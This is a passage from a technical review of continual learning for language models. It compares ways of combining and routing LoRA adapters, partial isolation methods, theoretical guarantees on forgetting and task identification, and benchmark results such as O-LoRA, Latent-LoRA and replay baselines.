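The system could also use both adapters at once. *LoRA Soups* (Prabhakar, Li and colleagues, 2024) studied tasks that combine two skills, but none that combine more. One task, close to the hospital's, was answering questions about biomedical texts with one adapter trained on biology textbooks and another on reading comprehension. The method freezes both adapters and learns only how strongly to apply each one in each layer, using a small sample of the two original datasets. It needs no examples of the combined task. On arithmetic problems that the model solves by writing code, it beat other ways of merging adapters by 43%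 on average, and beat a single larger adapter trained on both datasets by 12%.

### Four ways to use stored adapters

A layer with n stored adapters can compute

y = Wx + c_1 B_1A_1x + c_2 B_2A_2x + … + c_n B_nA_nx,

where each c sets how strongly one adapter counts. The system can choose one adapter, blend several with weights that depend on the input, add them all at full strength, or merge them in advance into a single update that serves every input.

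Suppose the base weight in the one-weight model is θ = 3. Task A needs θ = 0, so its adapter learns −3, and task B needs θ = 1, so its adapter learns −2.

| Use | Strength of each adapter | Resulting θ | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one | 1 for the right adapter, 0 for the other | 0 for A, 1 for B | 0 | 0 |
| Blend by weight | 0.9 for the right adapter, 0.1 for the other | 0.1 for A, 0.9 for B | 0.02 | 0.005 |
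| Add all | 1 for both | −2 | 8 | 4.5 |
| Merge into one | 0.5 for both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

Both adapters stay frozen in every row, so the losses come entirely from how the system combines them. Take an input x from the first task. When only the first adapter existed, the layer's output was Wx + B_1A_1x. Once the system adds a second adapter, the output is

Wx + B_1A_1x + B_2A_2x.

The first adapter is unchanged, but it learned to correct Wx without the second adapter's term, B_2A_2x. The output for the first task's inputs stays the same only if that term happens to be zero for them, and ordinary training does nothing to ensure this. In a deep network, the altered output is also the next layer's input, so the error can grow from layer to layer. Merging has the same problem, usually in a milder form, because it scales down or trims the extra term. But it also weakens the adapter trained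 for the input's task.

Adding the adapters does so badly in the table because both lower θ by at least 2, and the sum applies this shared reduction twice. *LatentSkill* (2026) tries to avoid this by splitting each skill's adapter into components and including the shared ones only once. In a simulated household, merging a skill for examining objects with one for picking them up raised success on the examining tasks from 8 to 11 out of 13 in familiar settings and from 13 to 14 out of 18 in new ones. These results are encouraging, but the test was very small.

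With larger models, the damage from plain addition can be serious. Aharon and colleagues added four adapters, for maths, code, general language and medicine, to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Accuracy fell from the base model's 70.7% to 60.3% on school maths problems, and from 62.8% to 44.5% on a coding test. Halving every adapter's strength raised the scores to 70.5% and 56.1%. None of the adapters improved school maths when used alone, so the recovery shows that weaker adapters do less harm to the base model's skills, but it provides little evidence about whether a merged model keeps what the adapters learned.

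In *New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested merged models on the adapters' own tasks. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama on six language-understanding tasks, averaging the adapters gave a mean score of 0.016 out of 1, while RegMean, which fits the merged weights to data by least squares, reached 0.631. On a set of reasoning puzzles, averaging scored 0.392 and RegMean 0.439, so the damage from simple averaging depends heavily on the tasks.

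Their own method, READ, reached 0.823 on the language tasks. It places a small matrix G between the stacked factors of all the adapters, so the total update is BGA. If G is the identity matrix, the update is the plain sum of the adapters' terms. Other entries of G can connect the input side of one adapter to the output side of another. READ lets a new adapter use the input sides of old adapters, but not the reverse. This leaves each old adapter's term unchanged, but the new adapter's term is still added to the output on old inputs. READ trains the new entries of G on data from all the tasks so far, which probably helps keep that term harmless but requires the old data.

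How each adapter is initialised also matters. Zeng and colleagues add up all their adapters at a quarter of full strength. The final average score was 77.2% when each adapter started as a copy of the previous one, but only 30.0% when each started afresh. Copying makes each later adapter a further-trained version of the earlier ones, so the method seems to depend on the adapters not being independent.

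Software can also merge adapters incorrectly by averaging the factors A and B separately instead of averaging their products. Suppose one adapter has B = 2 and A = 1, and another has B = −2 and A = −1. Both updates equal 2, so their average should also be 2. Averaging the factors gives B = 0 and A = 0, so the merged update is 0. In general, multiplying averaged factors produces cross-terms such as B_1A_2, which pair one adapter's output side with another's input side. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) gives the algebra and merges the products for this reason.

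Blending can limit the disturbance by giving irrelevant adapters little or no weight. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) combines the outputs of up to 20 adapters for each input and found little sign of destructive interference. *Scaling Continual Learning to 300+ Tasks with Bi-Level Routing Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) found no further gain from using more than three, and attributes this to noise from unrelated tasks. The right number presumably depends on how similar the stored adapters are.

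Merging adapters removes the need to choose one at test time, but as *LoRAWeaver* (2026) points out, a merged adapter applies the same mixture to every input. It is hard to predict whether that mixture will help. *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering* (2026) merged an adapter for Portuguese oil-drilling reports with one for question answering, and the combination improved some models but not others.

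### Methods that isolate only partly

An old task is fully isolated if later training changes none of the weights it uses and no weights trained later are active when it runs. Progressive networks, PackNet, Piggyback and methods that select a single frozen adapter all meet this standard when the system has the correct task label. Several other methods that researchers describe as isolation, or group with it, do not meet it.

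**O-LoRA**, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, trains a new LoRA adapter for each task, freezes the old ones and adds them all to the base model. To reduce interference, it penalises a new adapter whose directions overlap with those of earlier ones. In the notation used here, the penalty on adapter t is

λ Σ_{i<t} ‖B_iᵀB_t‖²,

the sum of the squared entries of each product. It is zero when every column of B_t is perpendicular to every column of the earlier B's, so that the new adapter changes the output in directions the old ones did not use. That reduces clashes between adapters, but B_2A_2x is still not zero on the first task's inputs, and later layers may well respond to it.

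O-LoRA's penalty does help. On a sequence of 15 text tasks, adding new adapters without the penalty gave a final average score of 61.2%, compared with 69.6% for O-LoRA. Using a separate model for each task gave 78.1%.

*JumpLoRA* (Dragomir, Pintilie and colleagues, 2026) makes each update, BA, sparse. It learns a threshold for each layer and sets entries whose absolute value is below it to zero. Because B starts at zero, applying a threshold from the start would block all learning, so the method trains normally for a while and then phases the threshold in. The initial threshold leaves as many non-zero entries as A and B have trainable parameters, which is about 0.4% of the entries for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at rank 8.

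Sparse updates are less likely to change the same weights, but they still can. After each task, JumpLoRA adds the update to the base weights and discards the adapter. It keeps no masks, so it can't mask out later tasks' weights when an old task runs, as PackNet can. Every task runs on the same final weights, so even two updates that change entirely different weights can interfere with each other.

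**Evolving parameter isolation** trains all of a language model's weights except a protected 1%, without using adapters. In *Parameter Importance is Not Static*, Lin, Xue and colleagues (2026) choose the protected weights by a running average of squared gradients, similar to the importance values in EWC. They rescale this average within each layer so that the protected weights don't all come from layers with large gradients. Every 500 steps, the method updates the selection, locking weights that have become important and releasing others.

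Updating the list of protected weights scored better than keeping it fixed on all four models tested. But the method doesn't permanently protect any weight for an old task. It chooses weights using an average that follows recent gradients, so a weight that mattered only to an earlier task can drop off the list, and later training can then overwrite it. The method is closer to regularisation, but with a temporary lock on weights instead of a penalty for changing them.

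*Functional Subnetwork Localization for Efficient Continual Learning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also divides up the shared weights, but by the type of thinking an instruction calls for. It sorts instructions into six categories, from remembering to creating, and training on each category updates only the weights most sensitive to it. The six sets of weights hardly overlap, but two successive tasks that both call for analysis would still train the same set. The whole network also runs on every input.

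*C-LoRA* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) replaces separate adapters with a single one. It puts a small matrix R between the adapter's two factors, B and A, giving BRA, and splits R into a frozen part for old tasks and a trainable part for the new one. The old tasks' contribution also depends on A and B, which keep training, so it can change even though its part of R is frozen. A constraint on the new part is meant to keep such changes small.

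**Shared expert pools** hold multiple adapters, or "experts", and a router activates a few of them for each input. A pool can fully isolate tasks if it gives each one its own experts and freezes them. Often, though, several tasks train the same expert, so learning a new task can interfere with what the expert learned from earlier ones. *CP-MoE* (2026) describes the trade-off: keeping experts too separate prevents related tasks from sharing what they have in common, while merging the experts' knowledge too aggressively overwrites what earlier tasks need.

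## What theory says separation guarantees

If the base model and the stored adapter are unchanged, and the system chooses the same adapter for an input as before, its output for that input will also be unchanged, because it repeats the same calculation. This guarantee is the main argument for parameter isolation. It holds however many tasks come later and however much they differ from the old ones. Regularisation and replay offer no comparable guarantee, since both let later training change the weights that old tasks use.

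The guarantee holds only for the kind of input the adapter was trained on. If a hospital changes the format of its records, the medical adapter may do worse even though its weights have not changed.

### Where the premises fail

Updating the base model breaks the guarantee for every adapter. In the one-weight model, suppose the base weight is 3 and the adapters are −3 for task A and −2 for task B. If the developers improve the base model and its weight moves to 2.5, the adapted weights become −0.5 and 0.5. The loss rises from zero to 0.5 on A and 0.125 on B. The developers must either keep a copy of the old base model or retrain the adapters.

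A shared output layer can do even more damage. Image classifiers often have a single layer that scores all the classes learned so far, and it keeps training as new classes arrive. In *The Geometry Is the Memory*, Heidari, Veasey and Tepper (2026) split CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, into 20 tasks and gave each one a frozen LoRA adapter. When the output layer trained on each task in turn with no correction, final accuracy was 9.1%. Rebalancing that layer with stored features from the old classes raised final accuracy to 86.5%, with the same adapters and router. Language models usually avoid this problem because their output layer belongs to the frozen base model.

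If all categories share one trainable router, training it on a new category can also change its choices for old ones. In *Learning Representations for Parameter-Free Retrieval in Continual Fine-Tuning of Pre-Trained Models*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) call this retriever forgetting. They avoid it by fitting a separate statistical summary for each adapter and then freezing it.

Even then, as Heidari and colleagues point out, each new category adds an adapter that competes for inputs. Suppose a question about drug doses scores 0.6 for the medical adapter and 0.3 for the legal one. If a new veterinary adapter scores 0.7, the question goes to the wrong adapter, although neither old score has changed. When old scores are fixed and each input goes to the adapter with the highest score, a new adapter can take inputs from an old one but can't send it any, so routing accuracy on the old categories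 can only stay level or fall.

When Heidari and colleagues always supplied the correct adapter, forgetting was 1.3 percentage points, compared with 5.2 when their router chose and blended three adapters. The base model and adapters were frozen, so the remaining 1.3 points must come from the output layer, which the system recalculates over more classes after every task.

### What orthogonality does and does not bound

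Systems that add or blend adapters lose the guarantee, because a new adapter's term enters the output for old inputs. In *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning*, Marchetta, Alessandroni and colleagues (2026) exactly analysed a small network that learns one artificial task and then another through a LoRA update. In this setting, a higher rank helps transfer only until it matches the number of dimensions the new task needs, but forgetting keeps growing with rank.

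Many methods try to limit forgetting by making adapters orthogonal, as O-LoRA does with its penalty on overlapping directions. If the penalty reaches zero, the two updates are perpendicular when flattened into vectors, but the model's output on the old task can still change.

Heidari and colleagues give a counterexample with two inputs and two outputs. The old adapter adds the first input to the first output, and the new adapter adds the second input to the second output. The adapters share no input or output direction, so the penalty is zero. For an old-task input of (1, 1), the old adapter alone adds (1, 0) to the output, but the two together add (1, 1). Any later layer that depends on the second output receives a different value.

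A penalty that compares only the two adapters can't make the new adapter's term zero on old inputs, because the penalty contains no information about those inputs. Requiring the term to be zero may also be too strict to be useful. If the old inputs vary in every direction, only an update of zero meets the requirement, and the new adapter then learns nothing.

A stronger bound comes from Rahimi Azghan, Gudur and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-LoRA*, who train only a small matrix between two frozen factors. If δ_i and δ_j are the changes that two adapters make to a layer's output, then

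|δ_i · δ_j| ≤ ‖M_ij‖ × ‖z‖²,

where M_ij is a product of the two adapters' trained matrices, scaled by the frozen factors, and z is a projection of the input that training cannot alter. Their penalty shrinks M_ij directly, so it limits the overlap for every input. Ordinary LoRA has two trainable factors, and a penalty on the input factor alone gives no such bound because the output factors can still overlap.

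But even this bound limits only the overlap between the two changes, not the size of the unwanted one. In the counterexample, the changes (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a product of zero, which satisfies the bound, yet the output still changes.

Orthogonality may still help in practice, as it did for O-LoRA, which keeps every adapter active on every input. In Heidari and colleagues' system, which blends only three adapters, removing a similar orthogonality penalty changed accuracy by +1.1, −1.3 and +0.3 points on three image benchmarks. The penalty probably matters less when a router already excludes most of the irrelevant adapters.

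### Two problems when there is no task label

Choosing a single adapter avoids interference, but without a task label the choice itself can be wrong. Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, split class-incremental learning into two parts:

P(class j of task k | x) = P(class j | task k, x) × P(task k | x).

The first factor is within-task prediction, or choosing the right class once the task is known, and the second is task identification. If a model gives the right class a probability of 0.9 within its task and the right task a probability of 0.8, the right answer gets 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 overall. The formula assumes that no input belongs to two tasks, or to two classes within a task.

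Kim and colleagues measure each part by its cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, here 0.11 + 0.22 = 0.33, so the total loss is small exactly when both losses are small. This holds for any trained classifier, whether it uses regularisation, replay or isolation.

Isolation protects the first factor but does not by itself improve the second. The table shows the effect on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, using image networks that Kim and colleagues trained from scratch. HAT uses masks to protect the weights that matter to earlier tasks, SupSup finds a separate subnetwork for each task, and DER++ replays stored images.

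| Method | Family | Accuracy with task label | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DER++ | Replay | 84.0% | 53.7% |
| HAT | Isolation | 84.0% | 41.1% |
| SupSup | Isolation | 87.9% | 44.6% |
| HAT + CSI | Isolation | 92.0% | 63.3% |
| SupSup + CSI | Isolation | 93.0% | 65.1% |

Isolation matches or beats replay when the model is given the task label. Without the label, HAT misclassifies about half of the images it classified correctly with it, and both isolation methods do worse than the replay method DER++. Kim and colleagues suggest that replay has an advantage in this case because the network can learn from old examples what does not belong to the current task.

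An isolated model can learn this in other ways. CSI, the addition in the last two rows, trains each task's model to distinguish its own images from rotated copies, which stand in for unfamiliar inputs. CSI needs no old data, and adding it put both isolation methods ahead of DER++. Some of the gain came from better within-task prediction, but task identification also improved. The share of HAT's correct answers that stayed correct without the task label rose from 49% to 69%.

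CSI works as an out-of-distribution detector, a model that flags inputs unlike its training data. Kim and colleagues prove that good detectors for every task give good task identification, and vice versa. Their construction scores each task by dividing its detector's score by the sum of all the detectors' scores. If the right task's detector gives 0.99 and every other detector gives 0.01, the right task scores 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.09) = 92% with ten tasks but only 50% with 100, so the detectors have to improve as tasks accumulate.

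Later papers modify this approach. Lin, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction*, argue that ordinary detectors ignore useful information, because a continual learner has already learned the competing tasks and so can compare their likelihoods. *Towards a General Framework for Continual Learning with Pre-training* (2023) adds a third term for predicting a class across all the tasks so far.

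### How much a wrong adapter costs

In Kim and colleagues' setting, identifying the wrong task always gives the wrong answer, because each class belongs to one task. Language tasks are often more forgiving, because their categories can overlap. If p is the proportion of inputs that get the right adapter, the expected score is

p × (score with the right adapter) + (1 − p) × (score with a wrong one).

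| Right adapter's score | Wrong adapter's score | Correct routing | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 40 | 95% | 87.5 |
| 90 | 40 | 70% | 75 |
| 90 | 80 | 70% | 87 |

The loss compared with perfect routing is the routing error rate times the gap in performance between the right adapter and the wrong one. A router that is wrong 30% of the time loses 15 points when that gap is 50 points, but only 3 when it is 10. Routing accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to how well a system performs. Heidari and colleagues found that classification accuracy was higher than routing accuracy on two of their three image benchmarks, because some images could still be classified correctly with another task's adapter.

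The same formula shows when isolation beats a shared model. Suppose a shared model trained with replay averages 85. If isolation scores 90 with the right adapter and 40 with the wrong one, it must route more than 90% of inputs correctly to do better. If the wrong adapter scores 80 instead, the threshold falls to 50%.

These calculations assume that misrouted inputs are otherwise typical. In practice, routers are more likely to misroute inputs between similar categories, which reduces the harm, but these inputs may also be harder than average.

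If routing accuracy on task A falls from 100% to 70% as other categories arrive, the task's score in the first example drops from 90 to 75. The usual metric counts this as 15 points of forgetting, although no adapter has changed.

### When a router can be reliable

Le and colleagues prove a bound on how often inputs are sent to the wrong adapter when their frozen summaries are used for routing. Each summary describes the features an adapter produces on its own task as a set of bell-shaped clusters. An input goes to the adapter whose clusters fit it best. The bound falls exponentially as the distance between the clusters increases, and it falls faster when the features have more dimensions.

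The separation needed for a given error rate grows at most logarithmically with the number of tasks. In the paper's 768-dimension example, going from 10 tasks to 100 raises the main term of the requirement by only about 9%. This is consistent with the drop from 92% to 50% in the detector example, because the detectors there did not improve as competitors were added. Here, a small increase in separation makes each competitor much less likely to win.

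The proof assumes that the features follow these clusters. It also requires extra separation if a competing cluster is much tighter than the correct one. It does not show that real categories are far enough apart, and two neighbouring medical specialties may not be.

Routing is easier when several inputs are known to come from the same task, because the adapter for the whole batch can be chosen by a vote over the individual routing decisions. If each input has a 20% chance of going to the wrong adapter, Le and colleagues' bound guarantees that the vote is wrong at most 1% of the time for a batch of 21. If the chance is 40%, the same guarantee requires 226 inputs, and at 50% or more the bound gives no guarantee for any batch size. Voting suits a folder of similar documents better than unrelated questions from different users.

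### Limits on any continual learner

Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, give reasons to doubt that a better algorithm could solve continual learning in general and make isolation unnecessary. They treat each task as a set of acceptable weights, for instance those that keep the error below some limit. An optimal learner must always have weights that are acceptable for every task so far, whichever permitted tasks arrive.

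In the earlier two-weight model, (1, 1) and (0, 2) both solve task A, but only (0, 2) also solves task B. A learner that finishes task A at (1, 1) and keeps no other information cannot tell that (0, 2) would also have worked. To be safe against any later task, it must keep enough information to reconstruct every solution still possible. Knoblauch and colleagues call this perfect memory and prove that, under fairly mild conditions, optimal learners need it.

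They also prove that optimal continual learning is NP-hard when the sets of acceptable weights can be complicated enough, so no fast general method is known. Their claim that this applies even to simple linear models needs qualification. If the learner stores every old constraint as a linear inequality, finding weights that satisfy them all is a linear programming problem, which computers can solve efficiently. The difficulty for linear models must therefore depend on how the learner represents what it remembers.

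Knoblauch and colleagues argue that their result explains why replay tends to beat regularisation, since stored examples let a learner approximately reconstruct the old constraints. This seems plausible, but a small buffer is far from perfect memory, so the theorem can't be used to predict how well replay will work.

When the task label is given, isolation avoids the search for weights that suit every task, but its memory use grows in proportion to the number of tasks. *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng, 2022) proves that, in the worst case, any continual learner that goes through the tasks only once needs memory that grows this way. An algorithm can use much less memory if it can make a number of passes that grows logarithmically with the number of tasks. Real tasks are also often related, so they may need less memory than the worst case.

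### Exact results for linear models

Linear regression is simple enough for researchers to calculate forgetting exactly. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (2022) studies one shared model that trains on each task in turn with no protection against forgetting. Some task sequences cause no forgetting, while others cause the maximum possible. *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026) uses a different simplified setting and finds that a model can forget a task even when training replays all the old data, if the accumulated noise from later tasks outweighs that task's signal. Learning the tasks with stronger signals first can help.

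*Theory on Mixture-of-Experts in Continual Learning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compares one shared linear model with several separate ones, called experts. In each round, one of N tasks arrives at random, so tasks recur. A router sends the whole dataset to a single expert. Each dataset has fewer examples than the expert has weights, so many sets of weights fit the data exactly, and training moves the expert to the set nearest its current weights.

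With one expert, the long-run error is the average squared distance between the true weights of two tasks drawn at random, where the same task can be drawn twice. If there are two tasks a squared distance of 4 apart, the error approaches 2. More training does not reduce this error, because the expert keeps moving between the two solutions.

If there are sufficiently more experts than tasks, each expert settles on one task after an initial period of exploration and then stops changing, so no new forgetting occurs. Average forgetting still includes the early forgetting, but spreads it over more rounds. If exploration lasts 101 rounds, average forgetting at round 1,001 is a tenth of what it was at round 101. If there are fewer experts than tasks, but enough to cover the groups of similar tasks, each expert handles one group. Some forgetting remains within a group, but it is small because the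 tasks are alike. Adding experts beyond this only prolongs exploration.

The router has to stop training once the experts have specialised. Otherwise, the part of its training that balances the load eventually makes the experts' scores almost equal, and the router starts sending tasks to the wrong experts. In simulations with six tasks in three groups, forgetting and error fell almost to zero when the router stopped training, and swung widely when it kept training. Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern with deep networks on small image datasets.

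This result supports separate weights for dissimilar tasks and shared weights for similar ones, but the model studied is very different from a language model with adapters. Its experts are linear and start from zero, not from a pretrained base model, and every dataset contains a signal that identifies its task. The tasks also recur, which gives the router time to learn which expert should handle each one. A real system may train on a category only once, and it can't permanently freeze its routing rule if it keeps adding categories.

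## Comparisons on language models

Researchers compared the three families on images before comparing them on language models. In *A continual learning survey* (2019), De Lange, Aljundi and colleagues split Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, into ten tasks of 20 classes. Each task had its own output layer, so every method was told which task each image came from. The replay methods could store 4,500 images, which take about as much memory as the importance values that regularisation needs. The table gives final average accuracy for three task orders.

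| Method | Family | Random order | Easy to hard | Hard to easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PackNet | Isolation | 49.1% | 50.6% | 43.2% |
| iCaRL | Replay | 47.3% | 46.3% | 43.3% |
| Memory-aware synapses | Regularisation | 46.9% | 44.0% | 42.0% |
| HAT | Isolation | 43.6% | 43.9% | 40.2% |
| EWC | Regularisation | 42.4% | 34.1% | 41.8% |
| Sequential fine-tuning | None | 21.3% | 23.3% | 21.2% |

iCaRL classifies an image by comparing its features with averages of stored examples. PackNet usually learned new tasks less well than the other methods, because it could train only the weights left over from earlier tasks. But it forgot nothing afterwards, while the other methods' small losses added up over ten tasks. HAT also forgot almost nothing, but it did worse than memory-aware synapses in all three task orders. The order of the tasks mattered as much as the choice of method family. PackNet beat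 EWC by more than 16 points when the tasks went from easy to hard, and by just over one point when they went from hard to easy.

The task label matters at least as much, since EWC did well on the split-digit task in van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias only when it had the label. The separate networks in that comparison had to divide a single parameter budget. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias argue that when the label is available, the challenge should be sharing what the tasks have in common rather than avoiding forgetting, which separate networks do by design.

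### One adapter per task, with the label

Lu made the comparison on Qwen3-8B, a recent language model, using six tasks from GLUE, a set of English tests such as judging sentiment and spotting paraphrases. One version of Lu's method, ReCoLoRA-TaskBank, trains a new adapter for each task, then freezes it, and is always given the right adapter at test time.

The single-model version, ReCoLoRA, keeps one set of weights for all tasks. Before each task, it splits each adapted weight matrix in two using singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into directions ranked by strength. The strongest directions continue to train slowly, and the rest stay frozen. Most of the learning happens in a new adapter, which is then merged into the matrix so that the next task starts from a model that includes what was learned on earlier tasks.

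| Method | Trained weights | Final average score | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCoLoRA-TaskBank | 15.3 million per task | 0.896 | 0 |
| ReCoLoRA, single model | 34.9 million | 0.886 | 0.014* |
| One LoRA adapter, rank 64 | 30.7 million | 0.880* | 0.029* |
| O-LoRA | 23 million in total | 0.872 | 0.026 |
| One LoRA adapter, rank 16 | 7.7 million | 0.863 | 0.041 |

The scores are means over three random seeds, except those with an asterisk, which come from one. Isolation beat the small LoRA adapter by 3.2 points, but a larger shared adapter closed about half of that gap, and ReCoLoRA's single model closed about 70% of it. Each TaskBank adapter has twice as many weights as the small LoRA adapter, which may account for some of the difference.

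The same numbers suggest that isolation had a cost. Because Lu averages forgetting over all six tasks, adding it to the final average gives the average best score. This is 0.905 for the small shared adapter and 0.896 for TaskBank. At its best on each task, the shared adapter was slightly better than the separate ones, perhaps because earlier tasks helped it with later ones. (Taking the best of several test results also flatters it a little.)

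Lu had first tried to protect old tasks inside one adapter by freezing the parts they used or by holding weights near their old values. Strong protection stopped the adapter from learning, and weak protection let the old behaviour drift. However, he did not include EWC or replay as baselines and used only one task order. The results also vary with the base model. On Mistral-7B, O-LoRA beat a single LoRA adapter by 2.1 points, and ReCoLoRA's single model scored from 0.791 to 0.863 depending on the seed.

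### Seven methods without the label

*Beyond Static Models* compares seven methods on T5-Large, an older model with under a billion parameters. None of the methods needs a task label at test time. The paper uses two benchmarks of 15 tasks each. Long Sequence contains only classification tasks, while SuperNI also includes tasks such as summarisation and dialogue. The scores in the table are averages over two task orders for each benchmark.

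| Method | Final average score | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| LFPT5 | 50.69 | 14.84 |
| TaSL | 50.01 | 12.16 |
| O-LoRA | 47.88 | 9.13 |
| C-LoRA | 46.05 | 14.67 |
| New adapters added without a penalty | 31.19 | 33.75 |
| EWC | 30.75 | 28.41 |
| One LoRA adapter, sequential fine-tuning | 26.15 | 40.08 |

The survey concludes that isolation-based methods balance stability and plasticity better than regularisation does. The size of EWC's deficit is doubtful, though. In one of the two Long Sequence orders, EWC scored lower than sequential fine-tuning (46.3 against 55.8) and forgot more (32.9 points against 19.8). Since EWC's penalty is meant to reduce forgetting, it was probably poorly tuned.

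The table is also a weak test of isolation, because none of the seven methods loads a single frozen adapter for each input. O-LoRA adds all its adapters together, and C-LoRA trains a single shared one. LFPT5, which has the highest average, learns soft prompts but also generates imitations of old examples and trains on them. The survey groups it with the isolation methods, whereas *ELLA* (Das Biswas, Zhang and colleagues) marks it as relying on replay. No method in the table replays stored examples.

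Task order again had a large effect on some methods. Sequential fine-tuning scored 34.5 in one Long Sequence order and 55.8 in the other, while O-LoRA's two scores were within two points of each other. On SuperNI, LFPT5 scored 39.0 in one order and 29.7 in the other.

### Latent-LoRA

Rahimi Azghan and colleagues used the same model and benchmarks to test Latent-LoRA, which does choose adapters according to the input. Its adapters are unusually small. The method applies singular value decomposition once to each base weight matrix W and keeps the r strongest directions as three frozen factors, U, Σ and V. Each task then trains only an r × r matrix R, and the layer uses

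W + UΣRVᵀ.

At the chosen rank of 32, R has 1,024 entries regardless of the size of W. Each task adds 147,000 weights to T5-Large, compared with 2.36 million for ordinary LoRA at rank 8. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the figures are 82,000 and 6.55 million.

The router needs no gradient training. After each task, the system takes every training input, looks up its tokens in the base model's frozen embedding table, and averages the resulting vectors. It then describes these averages, φ(x), by a Gaussian mixture, a set of bell-shaped clusters. All the clusters share one covariance matrix, which records how the averages spread, and the system can update it for a new task without old examples. For a new input x, the probability of task t is

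p(t | x) = p(φ(x) | t) / Σ_s p(φ(x) | s),

where the sum runs over all the tasks so far. The layer uses these probabilities to blend the stored matrices into one, Σ_t p(t | x) R_t. If an input is nine times as likely under the medical task as under the legal one, and no other task fits, the blend is 90% medical adapter and 10% legal adapter.

Averaging the embeddings discards word order, so the router can use only which words appear in the input. This was enough for SuperNI, where the router gave the correct task a probability near 1 for almost every input. The probability was lower for a few of the Long Sequence tasks. Rahimi Azghan and colleagues warn that the router may not reliably separate tasks with very similar inputs, such as two sentiment tasks from different domains.

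*Gated Integration of Low-Rank Adaptation for Continual Learning of Large Language Models* (Liang and Li, 2025) describes GainLoRA, which trains a gate for each new adapter. The next table averages the paper's T5-Large results over the two task orders of each benchmark.

| Method | SuperNI score | SuperNI forgetting | Long Sequence score | Long Sequence forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent-LoRA | 49.2 | 0.01 | 79.9 | 0.7 |
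| GainLoRA | 47.0 | 2.1 | 77.2 | 0.9 |
| LFPT5 | 34.4 | 15.8 | 67.0 | 13.8 |
| O-LoRA | 30.6 | 14.2 | 71.5 | 3.8 |
| EWC | 18.5 | 27.7 | 50.0 | 25.7 |
| One LoRA adapter, sequential fine-tuning | 7.9 | 47.8 | 39.7 | 37.4 |

The two methods that weight their adapters by input score highest on both benchmarks, and their lead is larger on SuperNI, where the tasks differ more. An ablation supports the view that this selection explains the lead. When Rahimi Azghan and colleagues removed Latent-LoRA's router and added up its frozen adapters, the average fell from 49.2 to 34.6 on SuperNI and from 79.9 to 71.7 on Long Sequence.

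Without the router, Latent-LoRA depends heavily on its penalty for overlapping adapters. Removing the penalty as well lowered the SuperNI average to 20.3. The penalty may matter much less with the router switched on, as Heidari and colleagues found for their own router on images, but the ablation does not test this.

Latent-LoRA also came first on three Llama models, where its average lead over GainLoRA on SuperNI was 2.4 to 2.6 points. The paper describes the lead as widening on larger models, but it was already 2.2 points on T5-Large. Latent-LoRA used rank 32 while the baselines used rank 8, but the comparison is less unfair than this suggests because Latent-LoRA still trained far fewer weights.

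Some of these results nearly match those in *Beyond Static Models*, so they do not independently confirm them. For LFPT5, the survey gives scores of 39.03, 29.70, 66.62 and 67.40, and Rahimi Azghan and colleagues give 39.03, 29.71, 66.62 and 67.40. Both also report one identical pair of results for TaSL, a score of 71.37 with forgetting of 6.20. Separate training runs would rarely agree to a hundredth of a point, so some rows probably come from the same source. The rows for O-LoRA and EWC differ by up to six points in a single order.

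### When replay beats O-LoRA

Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *From Weights to Features* and found a less consistent ranking. Their own method regularises by limiting changes to features rather than weights. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that expresses a model's internal activations using a small number of active features from a large dictionary. Each feature tends to represent one concept, whereas a single weight usually serves many.

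They argue that this is why EWC is too imprecise for language models. By their measure, protecting the neurons that mattered most to one task restricted another task's features 91% to 96% as much as the first task's own. Protecting features instead reduced this to 43% to 61%. EWC's results fit the argument. With a very strong penalty, the model kept 99% of what it learned but learned little, with an average score of 0.41 on each task just after training. With the penalty that scored best on validation data, this average rose to 0.58, but the model kept only 90% of what it learned.

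The method has two versions. One stores no old data and, during each new task, restricts features that the task does not use. The other keeps the internal activations from 200 training sequences per old task and penalises changes to the features on those sequences. The table shows final average scores on TRACE, which has eight varied tasks, including code completion, arithmetic and German text simplification, and on MedCL, which has ten biomedical tasks.

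| Method | TRACE, Gemma 2 9B | TRACE, Llama 3.1 8B | MedCL, Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| O-LoRA | 0.627 | 0.602 | 0.509 |
| Feature penalty with replay | 0.559 | 0.601 | 0.620 |
| Replay of 10% of old examples | 0.542 | – | – |
| Feature penalty, no old data | 0.539 | 0.575 | 0.501 |
| EWC | 0.524 | 0.564 | 0.477 |
| ELLA | 0.421 | – | – |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 0.379 | 0.556 | 0.482 |

On MedCL, the replay version beat O-LoRA by 0.111. On TRACE, O-LoRA won by 0.068 with Gemma, and the two were level with Llama.

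In both lopsided results, a single task accounts for more than half the gap. On MedCL, that task is PubHealth, a test of health claims, where the replay version scored 0.862 and O-LoRA 0.271. Without PubHealth, the replay version's lead would shrink from 0.111 to 0.057. On TRACE with Gemma, it is one of the two arithmetic tasks, where O-LoRA scored 0.704 and the replay version 0.387. With eight or ten tasks in a benchmark, one unusual task can determine which family appears to perform better.

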